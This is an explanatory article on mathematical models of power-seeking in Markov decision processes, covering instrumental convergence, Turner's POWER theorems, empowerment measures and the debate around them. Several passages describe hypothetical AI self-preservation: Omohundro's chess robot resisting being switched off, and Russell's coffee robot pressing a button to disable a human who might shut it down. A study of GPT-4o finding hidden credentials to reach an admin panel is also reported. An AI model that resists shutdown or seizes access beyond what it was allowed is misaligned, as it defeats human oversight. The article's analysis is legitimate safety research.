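# Formal models of power-seeking incentives in sequential decision environments

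## What is a sequential decision environment, and what is claimed about power in it?

A sequential decision environment is any situation in which an agent makes a series of choices and each choice affects which choices come next. Chess and driving across a city are both examples. One question in the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) is whether a capable agent would tend to gain power whatever its goal. Power here roughly means the ability to achieve many different goals. Since the mid-2010s, a small group of researchers has studied this question using mathematical models of sequential decision environments.

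Most of this research uses the Markov decision process (MDP), a model from 1950s operations research. An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. In chess, a state is a position and an action is a legal move. "Markov" refers to the restriction that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. Modellers can usually meet this restriction by including more information in the state. For example, whether a chess player may still castle depends on earlier moves, so the state has to include castling rights as well as the position of the pieces.

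The agent's goal is specified separately, by a reward function that assigns a number to every state. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) starts from a "rewardless MDP" so that the goal can be varied while the environment stays fixed. Most later theorems build on this paper, which later writers usually cite by its 2021 version.

### A fork with three branches

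The same paper contains a small environment that is handy for calculation. Its authors draw it as a state graph, with points for states and arrows for possible moves, and every move in it succeeds with certainty. (They label the states with little arrows; letters are easier to read.)

The agent begins at Start and can go to L0, the entrance of a left room; R0, the entrance of a right room; or X, which stands for shutdown. From L0 it must move to L1 or L2, and from R0 to R1 or R2. It can never return to an entrance or leave a room. Inside each room, it can move in either direction between the two inner states. In the right room it can also stay in R1 or R2. In the left room it can stay in L1, but from L2 it must move to L1. Once in X, it stays there.

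| State | Possible next states | Out-degree | States reachable from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | L0, R0, X | 3 | every state except Start |
| L0 | L1, L2 | 2 | L1, L2 |
| L1 | L1, L2 | 2 | L1, L2 |
| L2 | L1 | 1 | L1, L2 |
| R0 | R1, R2 | 2 | R1, R2 |
| R1 | R1, R2 | 2 | R1, R2 |
| R2 | R1, R2 | 2 | R1, R2 |
| X | X | 1 | X |

An arrow from a state to itself is a *self-loop*, which Turner and colleagues call a "1-cycle". R1 has one, but L2 does not. A *terminal state*, such as X, has a self-loop and no other outgoing arrow. The *out-degree* of a state is the number of different states the agent can reach from it in one step, so Start has out-degree 3 and L2 has out-degree 1. A state is *reachable* from another if some sequence of moves leads there. For example, R2 is reachable from Start in two steps but is not reachable from L1.

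The two rooms differ by one arrow, the missing loop at L2. This difference is easy to overlook because the entrances have the same out-degree and the same number of states behind them, but it matters once there is a reward to collect.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, for example "go right at Start, choose R1 at R0, then stay". The *discount rate*, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 by which the model shrinks a reward for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies two steps away counts for 0.81. The *optimal value* of a state s is the largest expected total of discounted reward that any policy can collect from there:

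V\*(s) = max over policies of E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

An optimal policy is one that attains this maximum from every state.

If the reward is 1 in R1 and 0 everywhere else, and γ = 0.9, the best policy reaches R1 after two steps and stays there, so the optimal value of Start is 0.81 + 0.729 + …, or 8.1. If the reward is in L2 instead, the agent still arrives after two steps, but it cannot stay because L2 has no loop back to itself. It has to alternate between L2 and L1 and collects the reward only every other step, which lowers the optimal value to about 4.3.

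The discount rate γ can change the best first move while the goal stays the same. Suppose L0 gives a reward of 1, R1 gives 0.5 and all other states give 0. Going left is worth γ, since the reward comes only once. Going right is worth half of γ²/(1 − γ), because the smaller reward arrives later but repeats at every step. Going left is better at γ = 0.5 (0.5 versus 0.25), and going right is better at γ = 0.9 (4.05 versus 0.9). The best move switches at γ = 2/3.

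### The thesis and the doubt about it

The claim about power is older than these models and was first stated informally. In *The Basic AI Drives*, an early and influential statement of it, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. These included improving themselves, protecting their goals, protecting themselves and acquiring resources.

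In *AGI-08 Talk*, a 2008 conference presentation of the paper, Omohundro (2009) used a chess-playing robot as his example. The robot can't play chess when it is switched off, so any action that lets this happen scores very badly by its own standard, and it will try to prevent it. It will also try to get space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, including chess. The argument requires only that the machine pick the actions most likely to achieve its goal, however it works inside. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the case for self-protection to a conditional: if the goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing none, the machine should try to stay on.

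The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. An instrumental value is something worth having as a means to something else. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is his plainest example. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more to achieve that goal if it survives, even if it places no value on its own existence.

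Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that power as such hardly appears in either text. Tarsney explains that later writers grouped survival, resources, information and better thinking together as "power" because they all increase an agent's ability to achieve its goals.

Many researchers think this line of thought projects human urges onto machines. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued this in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They wrote that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because intelligence helped our ancestors dominate others and reproduce. In their view, intelligence no more produces that drive than horns do, and animals have a survival instinct because of natural selection, which AI systems never went through.

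LeCun and Zador's argument somewhat misses Omohundro and Bostrom, since neither of them relies on an instinct. Bostrom opens his paper with a warning against reading human motives into machines. He disliked the word "drive" for the same reason, remarking that filing a tax return is a useful means to many human ends, yet nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. LeCun and Zador do rule out the simplistic version of the worry, that a clever machine will want power simply because clever apes did.

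The two sides argued in a public comment thread, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and textbook author, answered with an MDP in which the agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A "human" has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent can press a button that switches off the human. Russell said the optimal policy presses the button, though the model includes no hatred or survival instinct. Zador asked who had said this was optimal, since attacking people is risky and they may retaliate. Russell replied that it was optimal in the MDP as he had defined it. LeCun said he understood the argument, but that a robot that has delivered its coffee has no further reason to stay on, and that only a very foolish designer would leave safeguards out of the objective.

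Much of this disagreement is about which environment and reward function each side has in mind. Zador changed the transitions by adding retaliation, and LeCun changed the rewards. Even Russell's "however small" depends on a detail he left out, which is how much pressing the button reduces the value of the task. If pressing delays the coffee by one step, it multiplies that value by γ. Leaving the button alone multiplies it by 1 − p, where p is the chance that the human would otherwise switch the robot off before it finishes. The robot therefore does better by pressing only if γ is greater than 1 − p. With γ = 0.99 and a shutdown risk of one in a thousand, the optimal policy is to leave the human alone. Russell's conclusion holds for every nonzero risk only if pressing doesn't reduce the value of the task.

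A formal model requires such details to be stated explicitly, and Turner and colleagues wanted one for that reason. They noted both the speculation about power-seeking and the objection that it is anthropomorphic, and proposed to find out what follows from the structure of an MDP alone. An MDP consists of states, transitions and numbers, with no component that represents instinct, so a tendency that appears in it must have some other source. They used optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents, which is a considerable idealisation, and left it to future work to extend the theory to the policies that real systems learn.

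### Helping with goals, and being pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis joins with the word "implying". "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad also adds a stronger version, about pursuit to a catastrophic degree. He observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

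The same gap separates the two sides of a more recent exchange in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called this a very old argument and rejected its picture of how intelligence works. She argued that a person sent for a cup of coffee does not start by accumulating all the resources in the world. Mitchell can accept that more resources would make getting the coffee slightly more certain and still reject the conclusion that an agent will therefore seek them.

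In the MDP models, the two claims become two different calculations. To measure how helpful a state is for many goals, Turner and colleagues average its optimal value over many reward functions and normalise the result, which they call POWER. To find out whether agents would head for the state, they calculate for how many reward functions moving towards it is optimal. This second calculation still covers only optimal agents, so a reader who shares Mitchell's doubt can accept every theorem without giving it up. It also allows for exceptions. In the fork, an agent whose reward lies entirely in X does best to shut down at once, and the rooms and their options are useless to it.

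Someone must specify the environment's transitions before either calculation can begin. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of how AI could cause a catastrophe, makes this dependence explicit by fixing an environment model, a way of scoring the possible futures, and the history so far. Action *a* is then better than action *b* if taking *a* and continuing by a given rule has a higher expected score than taking *b* and continuing by the same rule. The same action can gain or lose instrumental value if the costs, the constraints or the alternatives change.

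Adding one arrow to the fork shows this. Suppose X keeps its loop but also has an arrow back to Start, as if someone might restart the machine. Then X, the branch that looked like death, is no longer terminal. An agent there can reach every state in the graph, whereas an agent that has entered a room can reach only the two states inside. For the goal that gives a reward of 1 in R1, at γ = 0.9, a detour through X delays the reward by two steps and lowers the value from 8.1 to about 6.6, while entering the left room lowers it to zero. Omohundro's one-sentence argument depends on the environment in the same way, since its second "if", that being off means playing no chess, could be false of a machine that its owners switch on again every morning.

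Bostrom claimed convergence across a wide range of situations as well as goals. Tarsney holds that the existing theorems give this claim only limited support, because they all make substantial assumptions about the situations the agent faces, and most also restrict the form of its goals. For example, a theorem proved for every reward function on one kind of graph doesn't establish convergence on other kinds.

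## How can the power of a state be measured?

The optimal value of a state measures how well an agent starting there can do at one goal. Turner and colleagues turn this value into a measure of power by averaging it over many reward functions and then making two corrections.

### From one goal to many

The average requires a probability distribution over reward functions. A simple choice is to give each state an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1. For each draw, the agent knows its reward function and follows the best policy for it, and the results are then averaged. Options have value here only because the agent chooses among them after learning its reward function. If it had to choose a policy before the draw, its expected reward would be 1/2 per step from any starting state, since all states have the same average reward.

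The result is the *average optimal value* of a state. At γ = 0.9 it is 5 for X and 6.5 for R1, so R1 ranks higher, as expected. But average optimal value has two flaws as a measure of power.

One problem with using optimal value to measure power is that it includes the reward of the state the agent is already in. Suppose the only reward is 1 in L0. The optimal value of L0 is then 1 and that of R0 is 0, even though an agent in L0 can't stay there or return to collect the reward again. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract the current state's reward, R(s), from its optimal value.

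The other flaw is that the number grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient. The average optimal value of X is 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99, although an agent in X can do nothing in either case. Once R(s) is gone, the remaining rewards have the weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1. (Multiplying by 1 − γ alone would leave them adding up to γ, and impatient agents would score too low.) With both corrections, the definition is:

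POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ],

where E is the average over the distribution of reward functions. POWER is thus a weighted average of the reward per step, counted from the next step onwards, for an agent that always plays its goal optimally. It is on the same scale as the rewards themselves.

### The fork again

In X the agent collects the same reward forever. That reward is a single uniform draw with an average of 1/2, so X has a POWER of 1/2 at every discount rate.

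From R1 the agent can stay or move to R2 and stay there, so it gets the larger of two draws. The chance that both draws fall below x is x², so the larger one averages 2/3. In general, the largest of k draws averages k/(k + 1). R2 and the entrance R0 score 2/3 for the same reason.

In the left room, L1 has reward a and L2 has reward b. If a is larger, the agent in L1 stays and earns a at every step. If b is larger, it alternates, earning b on the next step, then a, then b again. Discounting gives the b steps a total weight of 1/(1 + γ) and the a steps γ/(1 + γ). In both cases, the weighted average reward is (max(a, b) + γa)/(1 + γ). Since max(a, b) averages 2/3 and a averages 1/2, the POWER of L1 is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

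| State | POWER | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| R0, R1, R2 | 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| L0, L1 | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.611 | 0.588 | 0.583 |
| L2 | (1/2 + 2γ/3)/(1 + γ) | 0.556 | 0.579 | 0.583 |

The missing loop at L2 therefore lowers the POWER of the left entrance, and lowers it more for a patient agent than for an impatient one. An agent that cares almost only about its next step loses hardly anything at L0, because it can still step into whichever inner state is better, even though it can't remain in L2.

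In the fork, a very patient agent has the most POWER at Start, about 0.81, because all the branches are still open. Every move from Start reduces its POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore define power-seeking by comparing actions. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. Going right at Start seeks more POWER than going left, even though it leaves the agent with less than it had at Start.

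### Limits on how POWER can vary

A policy can at best earn the highest reward in the environment at every step, so the POWER of a state is at most the average of that highest reward. For eight states with uniform rewards, this bound is 8/9. A state attains it if the agent can move from that state to any state in one step and stay there. Start falls below the bound, partly because the agent can pass through some of the states reachable from it, such as L0 and R0, but cannot stay in them.

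POWER is also continuous in γ, and its rate of change is bounded. It therefore has a definite value at γ = 0 and γ = 1, where the formula breaks down (it divides by zero at γ = 0, and the optimal value is generally infinite at γ = 1). At γ = 0, if rewards are independent and identically distributed and moves are deterministic, a state's POWER depends only on its out-degree. Because POWER is continuous at γ = 1, an action that seeks strictly more POWER than another there also does so when γ is close enough to 1.

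A third result limits how much POWER can change when the agent makes a move it can undo. If all rewards lie between b and c, and two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). This is because an agent in the worse state can go to the better one and carry on from there, so it loses at most one step's worth of reward, which has a weight of only 1 − γ. L1 and L2 are such a pair. At γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.1 and the actual difference is 0.009.

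For patient agents, then, POWER can drop sharply in one deterministic move only if the agent can't immediately go back. In the version of the fork where somebody may restart the machine, X has an arrow back to Start. The two states can therefore reach each other in one step, and their POWER differs by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Without the arrow, the gap for a very patient agent is about 0.31.

### Power to do what?

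These numbers depend on the distribution of rewards. If the only possible goal is to be in X, with a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere, X has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, and every state in the two rooms has a POWER of 0. So X does not have less POWER than R1 under every distribution. The theorems compare a distribution with its rearrangements over the states, called its orbit.

POWER also doesn't measure power over other people. Thorstad observes that an agent has more power in this sense when it is in a better expected position to achieve its goals. Those goals might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Concluding that the agent also has power over humans requires a further argument about how its options and theirs affect each other.

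The state with more POWER can also be the one that fewer goals lead to. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019), a post by the POWER paper's first author, gives the example of someone choosing between college, which opens two careers, and trade school, which opens a third and still allows college afterwards. Trade school gives more power because it leaves all three careers open. But if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, going straight to college is best two times in three, because in those cases the best career is one that college opens and trade school would only delay it. The published paper has a small graph with the same pattern. For a very patient agent with uniformly distributed rewards, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal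 with probability 2/3.

### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced *empowerment*, a measure of power that does not depend on goals. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) restates it as the maximum mutual information between a sequence of n actions and the observation that follows. Mutual information is how many bits of information one variable provides about another, so empowerment is high when an agent's actions can make a large and reliable difference to what it observes next. If each action has only one possible outcome in a given state and the agent observes the state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent could be in after n steps.

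Oddly, the missing loop in the fork makes no difference to empowerment. After any number of steps, an agent that starts at L0 can be in either L1 or L2, and one that starts at R0 can be in either R1 or R2. Both entrances therefore have an empowerment of exactly one bit at every horizon.

Turner and colleagues give further cases where empowerment and POWER disagree. In one graph, the number of states the agent can reach in n steps differs between even and odd n, so empowerment does not converge as the horizon grows, while POWER does, by continuity. They also compare two graphs in which the agent passes through a black state and later a red one. In the first, the agent can choose the best black state and the best red state independently, but in the second, some combinations are impossible. Empowerment is the same in both graphs at every n because it depends on which states the agent can reach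 at a given time, not on which combinations it can visit. If rewards are independent and identically distributed and γ is strictly between 0 and 1, POWER is higher in the first graph.

These cases count against the original definition more than against the idea behind it. Turner and colleagues suggest measuring the influence of actions on whole trajectories instead of on the state after n steps. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a definition of this kind, which in a deterministic environment counts the distinguishable trajectories. This definition does separate the rooms. Over three steps, an agent in R1 has eight possible trajectories (3 bits), while an agent in L1 has five (about 2.3 bits), because it can never spend two consecutive steps in L2.

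But this version still counts influence that nobody has any use for, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show with a robot that controls which parts of an environment respond to a person. The person has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it. Under one robot policy, seven switches respond but all four goals are blocked, and the person's empowerment is 9 bits. Under the other policy, the switches don't respond and the person can reach any of the goals with certainty, but empowerment is only about 3.7 bits. A robot built to maximise the person's empowerment would therefore choose the first policy.

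POWER avoids this mistake only if whoever chooses the distribution of rewards decides that the settings of the switches are not goals. If each of the 128 settings had its own independent reward, a patient person with no time limit could pick the best of 128 draws, for a POWER of about 0.99. If only the four goals and the option of staying put had independent rewards, the same person could pick the best of five, for a POWER of about 0.83.

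### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make that decision explicit. They want a measure that an AI system could use to protect the power of humans. Tarsney compares situations by the range of outcome probabilities an agent can bring about, but Heitzig and Potham begin with a list of possible goals, each of them a set of states. For every goal g they calculate a capability C, the discounted probability that the person would reach it if they pursued it. Individual power is then

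I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over the goals. Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain, and no others, has log₂ k bits of power.

They derive this form from a list of axioms. One axiom is that reliable options are worth more than uncertain ones, which requires the exponent ζ to be greater than 1. They suggest ζ = 2. With this value, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, which makes four outcomes achievable with probability 1/2 each, is worth 0 bits.

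Unlike POWER, Heitzig and Potham's individual power counts a goal as complete when the person first reaches it, even if they cannot stay. A missing loop like the one at L2 would therefore not lower the score, although it matters if the goal is to live somewhere rather than visit. The measure also relies on a model of how people actually behave, whereas POWER assumes optimal play.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that high individual power guarantees a certain amount of empowerment. But high empowerment does not guarantee that any goal is attainable, as the switches show. Goal revelation, the information an observer could get about a person's goal by watching what happens, links the two measures. It is not a safe substitute for individual power either. If an interface delivers each of two goals with probability 0.9 and somebody swaps its two outputs, the observer learns as much as before,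 but the person never gets what they want.

A further comparison used 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, built to exclude useless switches and swapped outputs. The rankings by empowerment and by a score that rises with individual power had an average correlation of 0.58. Goal revelation agreed with empowerment on the best state in 58% of environments, and agreed with the individual-power score in 42%. A finding about "power" under one of these definitions may therefore not hold under another.

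### What an agent can actually do

POWER can overstate an agent's power because it assumes that the agent finds the optimal policy. For example, it implies that any given person has the power to win the lottery, since there is a policy under which that person buys the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues discuss this problem in an appendix and define a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows for each goal.

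One example is a machine with an enormous number of actions. Going left leads to two end states that are easy to find. Going right leads to three, but only one action reaches the first, only one other reaches the second, and all the rest lead to the third. If rewards are uniformly distributed, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that has found the three easy end states scores 3/4, and one that knows all five scores 5/6. Ordinary POWER is higher on the right because it has more end states, but the left is better for an agent that knows only the easy ones. Learning about an environment can thus increase an agent's power without any change in its situation.

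*Active Inference* (2026) makes a similar distinction for empowerment between the control an agent could have in principle, the control it believes it has, and the control it can actually exercise.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, tried to measure the last of these from records of what AI agents did. Their "effective empowerment" is the information that an agent's actions carry about later states under the policy it actually follows. If rewards are spread uniformly over the states, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the average discounted reward. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4o had to find a username and password on a hidden page of a simulated shopping site before it could use the administrator's panel. It succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored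 −0.09. (True mutual information can't be negative, but the estimate is approximate.) The method thus detected a gain in access without being given any information that logging in mattered.

Empowerment was a less reliable measure when agents were incompetent. On a set of retail customer-service tasks, three models of different sizes passed only 3 to 7% of the time, and the smaller ones had higher empowerment. They invented many different invalid commands, which produced many different error messages, so they had a lot of influence over things that didn't help with the task.

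## When do more options make an action optimal for most goals?

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The first leads to end state A, and the second lets the agent choose between end states B and C. The agent cares only about where it ends up, and the three end states are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders:

| Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Best door |
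|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | first |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | first |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | second |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | second |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | second |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | second |

The first door is best in two cases and the second in four. This count doesn't depend on how likely each case is. Turner (2019), in the first version of the POWER paper, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, drew the rewards at random instead. The 2021 version counts rearrangements like these and uses them to define "most".

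The *orbit* of a reward function contains every reward function you can get by swapping its rewards between states. The six rows above form one orbit. In the fork, a reward function with eight different rewards has an orbit of 8! = 40,320 members. A reward function that gives 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere has an orbit of only eight members, one for each state where the 1 can go.

Action a is optimal for *most* reward functions, compared with action b, if every orbit has at least as many members for which a is optimal and b is not as members for which b is optimal and a is not. Members for which both are optimal don't count for either action. For example, if the end states are worth 10, 10 and 0, the orbit has three members. Both doors are optimal in the two where A is worth 10, and only the second door is optimal where A is worth 0, so the count is one to zero in favor of the second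 door.

The condition must hold within every orbit separately, which is stronger than holding for half of all reward functions taken together. It therefore rules out any family of goals, formed by rearranging the same rewards, in which nearly all favour the first door. Equal numbers satisfy the condition, so "most" can mean exactly half.

### What counts as an option

End states are easy to compare because the agent picks one. For longer paths, Turner and colleagues use the *visit distribution* of a policy, which is the number of times the agent visits each state (or the expected number, if moves are random), with a visit after t steps counting as γᵗ. In the fork, the policy "go right, choose R1, stay" has a count of 1 for Start, γ for R0 and γ²/(1 − γ) for R1. At γ = 0.9 these counts are 1, 0.9 and 8.1, which add up to 10, as the counts for any policy do at this discount rate.

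The value of a policy is the sum of each state's visit count times its reward. The optimal value of a state is therefore the highest value that any of its visit distributions gives, and these distributions are all the options the agent has there.

The agent has four options after going left at Start and six after going right. The table shows what each option does once the agent is past the entrance.

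| Left room | Right room |
|---|---|
| L1, L1, L1, … | R1, R1, R1, … |
| L1, L2, L1, L2, … | R1, R2, R1, R2, … |
| L2, L1, L1, … | R2, R1, R1, … |
| L2, L1, L2, L1, … | R2, R1, R2, R1, … |
| (impossible) | R2, R2, R2, … |
| (impossible) | R1, R2, R2, … |

Some of these options are useless. A visit distribution is *dominated* if no reward function makes it strictly better than all the others at any discount rate between 0 and 1. In the left room, the agent can always do as well as possible by either staying in L1 or starting in L2 and alternating, so the two middle options in the left column are dominated. In the right room, only staying in R1 and staying in R2 are non-dominated. Removing both arrows between R1 and R2 would eliminate four of the six options for an agent at R0, but the agent would still do as well as before at every goal.

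One set of options *contains a copy* of another if swapping certain pairs of states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. Here, swapping L0 with R0, L1 with R1, and L2 with R2 turns each option in the left column into the one beside it, so the right side contains a copy of the left. The left side can't contain a copy of the right because it has only four options and the right has six.

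### The two propositions

By Proposition 6.6 in the 2021 version, if the options at state s contain a copy of the non-dominated options at state s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most bounded reward distributions, at every discount rate γ from 0 to 1. "Most" is judged within each orbit, which is the set of distributions obtained from a given one by relabelling the states. If s also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, then for γ strictly between 0 and 1 it is false that s′ has at least as much POWER as s for most bounded reward distributions.

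R0 and L0 satisfy all of this with the swap above. So do R1 and X if one swaps only those two states. That swap turns staying in X forever into staying in R1 forever, and an agent in R1 can also move to R2 and stay there.

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and b, in the same state s. It requires that the options beginning with a contain a copy of the options beginning with b. There are two conclusions, each with a further condition:

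- If the agent can't return to s after taking b, then a leads on average to at least as much POWER as b, for most bounded distributions of rewards.
- If the agent can reach the states that lie beyond a and b only by taking one of these actions at s (or an action with the same effect), then a is at least as likely as b to be optimal, for most distributions of rewards, bounded or not.

Both conclusions hold at every discount rate γ from 0 to 1. If a also offers an option outside the copy that is non-dominated among all options available at s, neither conclusion holds in reverse when γ is strictly between 0 and 1.

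Going right at Start meets every condition when compared with going left. The right side contains a copy of the left, the agent can never return to Start, and it can enter the rooms only through their entrances. The right side also lets the agent stay in R2 forever, which is outside the copy and strictly best for some goals. So going right tends to seek more POWER than going left, and it is optimal for most reward functions when the two are compared, however patient the agent is.

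The condition about returning is necessary because a policy takes the same action whenever it is in a given state. If the left room had a way back to Start, a policy that goes left would go left again on every return. The list of options beginning with "left" would then omit some of what an agent at L0 could do.

The other condition excludes shortcuts. Suppose Start had an extra arrow straight to R1. The right side would still contain a copy of the left, but going right would no longer be optimal for most reward functions. Of the eight goals that reward a single state, three (those with the reward in L0, L1 or L2) make going left optimal and going right not. Only two (those with the reward in R0 or R2) do the reverse, because an agent with a reward in R1 would take the shortcut.

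### Pairing each goal with a swapped one

The proof needs only one idea. Take any reward function R for which going left is optimal and going right is not, and let R′ be the same function after the swap between the rooms. Then:

value of left under R′ ≤ value of right under R < value of left under R ≤ value of right under R′.

The middle inequality is the assumption about R. The last inequality holds because every option on the left has a copy on the right, and this copy earns under R′ what the original earned under R. The first inequality holds for the same reason, since swapping twice restores the original rewards. (This is why the definition of a copy allows only swaps of pairs and not a rotation of three states.) Going right is therefore better than going left under R′. It is also at least as good as shutting down, because the swap does not change the reward in X.

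For example, at γ = 0.5, going left is better for the earlier goal with a reward of 1 in L0 and 0.5 in R1. Going right is better by the same amount for the swapped goal, which has a reward of 1 in R0 and 0.5 in L1.

Two different goals never have the same swapped version, so each goal in an orbit that prefers going left has its own partner that prefers going right. Goals that favour the left therefore can't be a majority of the orbit. But a goal that favours the right may have no partner that favours the left. For example, if the reward is 1 in both L2 and R2, the swap leaves the goal unchanged, and going right is better because R2 has a loop and L2 does not.

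The resulting majority can be very small. Of the eight goals that reward a single state, three favour the left and three favour the right, so the missing loop makes no difference. Another 28 goals give a reward of 1 in two states and 0 elsewhere. At γ = 0.9, going right is optimal but going left is not for ten of these goals, the reverse is true for eight, and both moves or neither are optimal for the other ten.

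The second door had a larger majority at the start because A can swap values with either B or C. Each goal that favours the first door therefore has two partners that favour the second. All of these partners are different, so four goals favour the second door and two favour the first. A single swap would guarantee only that at least as many goals favour the second door as the first.

### From random rewards to every reward function

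In the 2019 version, Turner assumed that all moves were deterministic and that each state's reward was drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. He wrote that little of interest could be proved without identical distributions, because someone could tailor a distribution to make any part of an environment attractive.

Even within this class, the choice of distribution mattered. In one small graph from the 2019 version, two moves are equally likely to be optimal if rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. If high rewards are more common than low ones (the chance of a reward below x is x² instead of x), one move is optimal with probability about 0.54 at γ = 0.5. A critic could reasonably ask why the uniform distribution, or any other, should determine which move counts as optimal for most goals.

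The main theorem of that version linked optimality to how much POWER a set of paths "contributes". With uniform rewards, if the paths through one state contribute 100 times as much as the paths through another, an optimal policy is at least 50 times as likely to take the first set. But a path's contribution includes only goals for which that path is already optimal, so the link is nearly true by definition. The contribution also differs from the POWER of the state that the paths go through. Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, credits Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy with noticing a subtle problem in his interpretation of the theorem. His example of college and trade school was part of the correction.

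The 2019 version already used symmetry, but to show that no tendency exists. If relabelling the graph can turn any useful path from a state into any other, all of these paths are equally likely to be optimal. To show that a tendency exists, the 2021 version requires only a one-sided match, in which the options on one side fit inside those on the other.

Orbits also dealt with the problem of tailored distributions. A distribution can still be chosen to favour the left room, but its orbit contains at least as many distributions that favour the right room. The old assumption that rewards are independent and identically distributed became a special case. Relabelling the states doesn't change such a distribution, so its orbit has a single member, and what holds for most of the orbit holds for that distribution. This is why R0 had more POWER than L0 under uniform rewards. The 2021 version also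 allows random moves.

The conclusions about AI became more cautious over the same period. The 2019 version emphatically concluded that optimal farsighted agents will usually acquire resources and generally avoid deactivation. In the 2021 version, Turner and colleagues caution that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an early blog post about the theorems, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected to its picture of what reward functions do in training.

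### Where the propositions give no answer

"Most" here refers to a count that weights every member of an orbit equally. Turning that count into a probability requires an assumption about how likely each member is to be the agent's goal. If a designer had a 99% chance of choosing a goal that favours the left room and a 1% chance of choosing its swapped partner, the agent would almost certainly go left, and the proposition would still be true. Turner and colleagues think that if one knows nothing else about an arbitrary reward function, one should expect it to favour power-seeking in these situations. They add that people do know more, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. There is a separate dispute about whether the swapped goals are relevant to real systems.

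The comparisons also hold only for two options at a time. If three end states A, B and C are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, A is worth more than B in half of the six possible orders, and B is worth more than C in half, so each comparison meets the standard for "most". But both comparisons hold together in only one order. The goals that satisfy one comparison may not satisfy the next, so the results can't be combined into a ranking that holds for most goals. Turner and colleagues give the same warning about POWER.

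Proposition 6.9 may not apply when some moves are more random than others. Suppose an agent at R0 ends up in the wrong inner state one time in a hundred, while every other move in the fork succeeds. An agent that enters the left room can still be certain of spending all its time after the entrance in L1. Nothing on the right matches this exactly, so the right side no longer contains the copy of the left that the proposition requires.

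Slips can also change how many goals favor each action. Among the eight goals that give −1 in one state and 0 elsewhere, without slips, going right is better for two and going left is better for one. Right is better if the bad state is L0 or L1, because an agent in the left room can avoid neither, and left is better if the bad state is R0. With slips, left is also better if the bad state is R1 or R2, because it avoids a 1% risk of landing there, so left is now better for three goals and right for two. The expected loss in the two new cases is only about 0.008 at γ = 0.9, but the count gives them the same weight as the others. If the same slips also happened at L0, the match would be exact again and the proposition would apply, so randomness alone is not the problem. However, real environments rarely have two regions whose probabilities match exactly.

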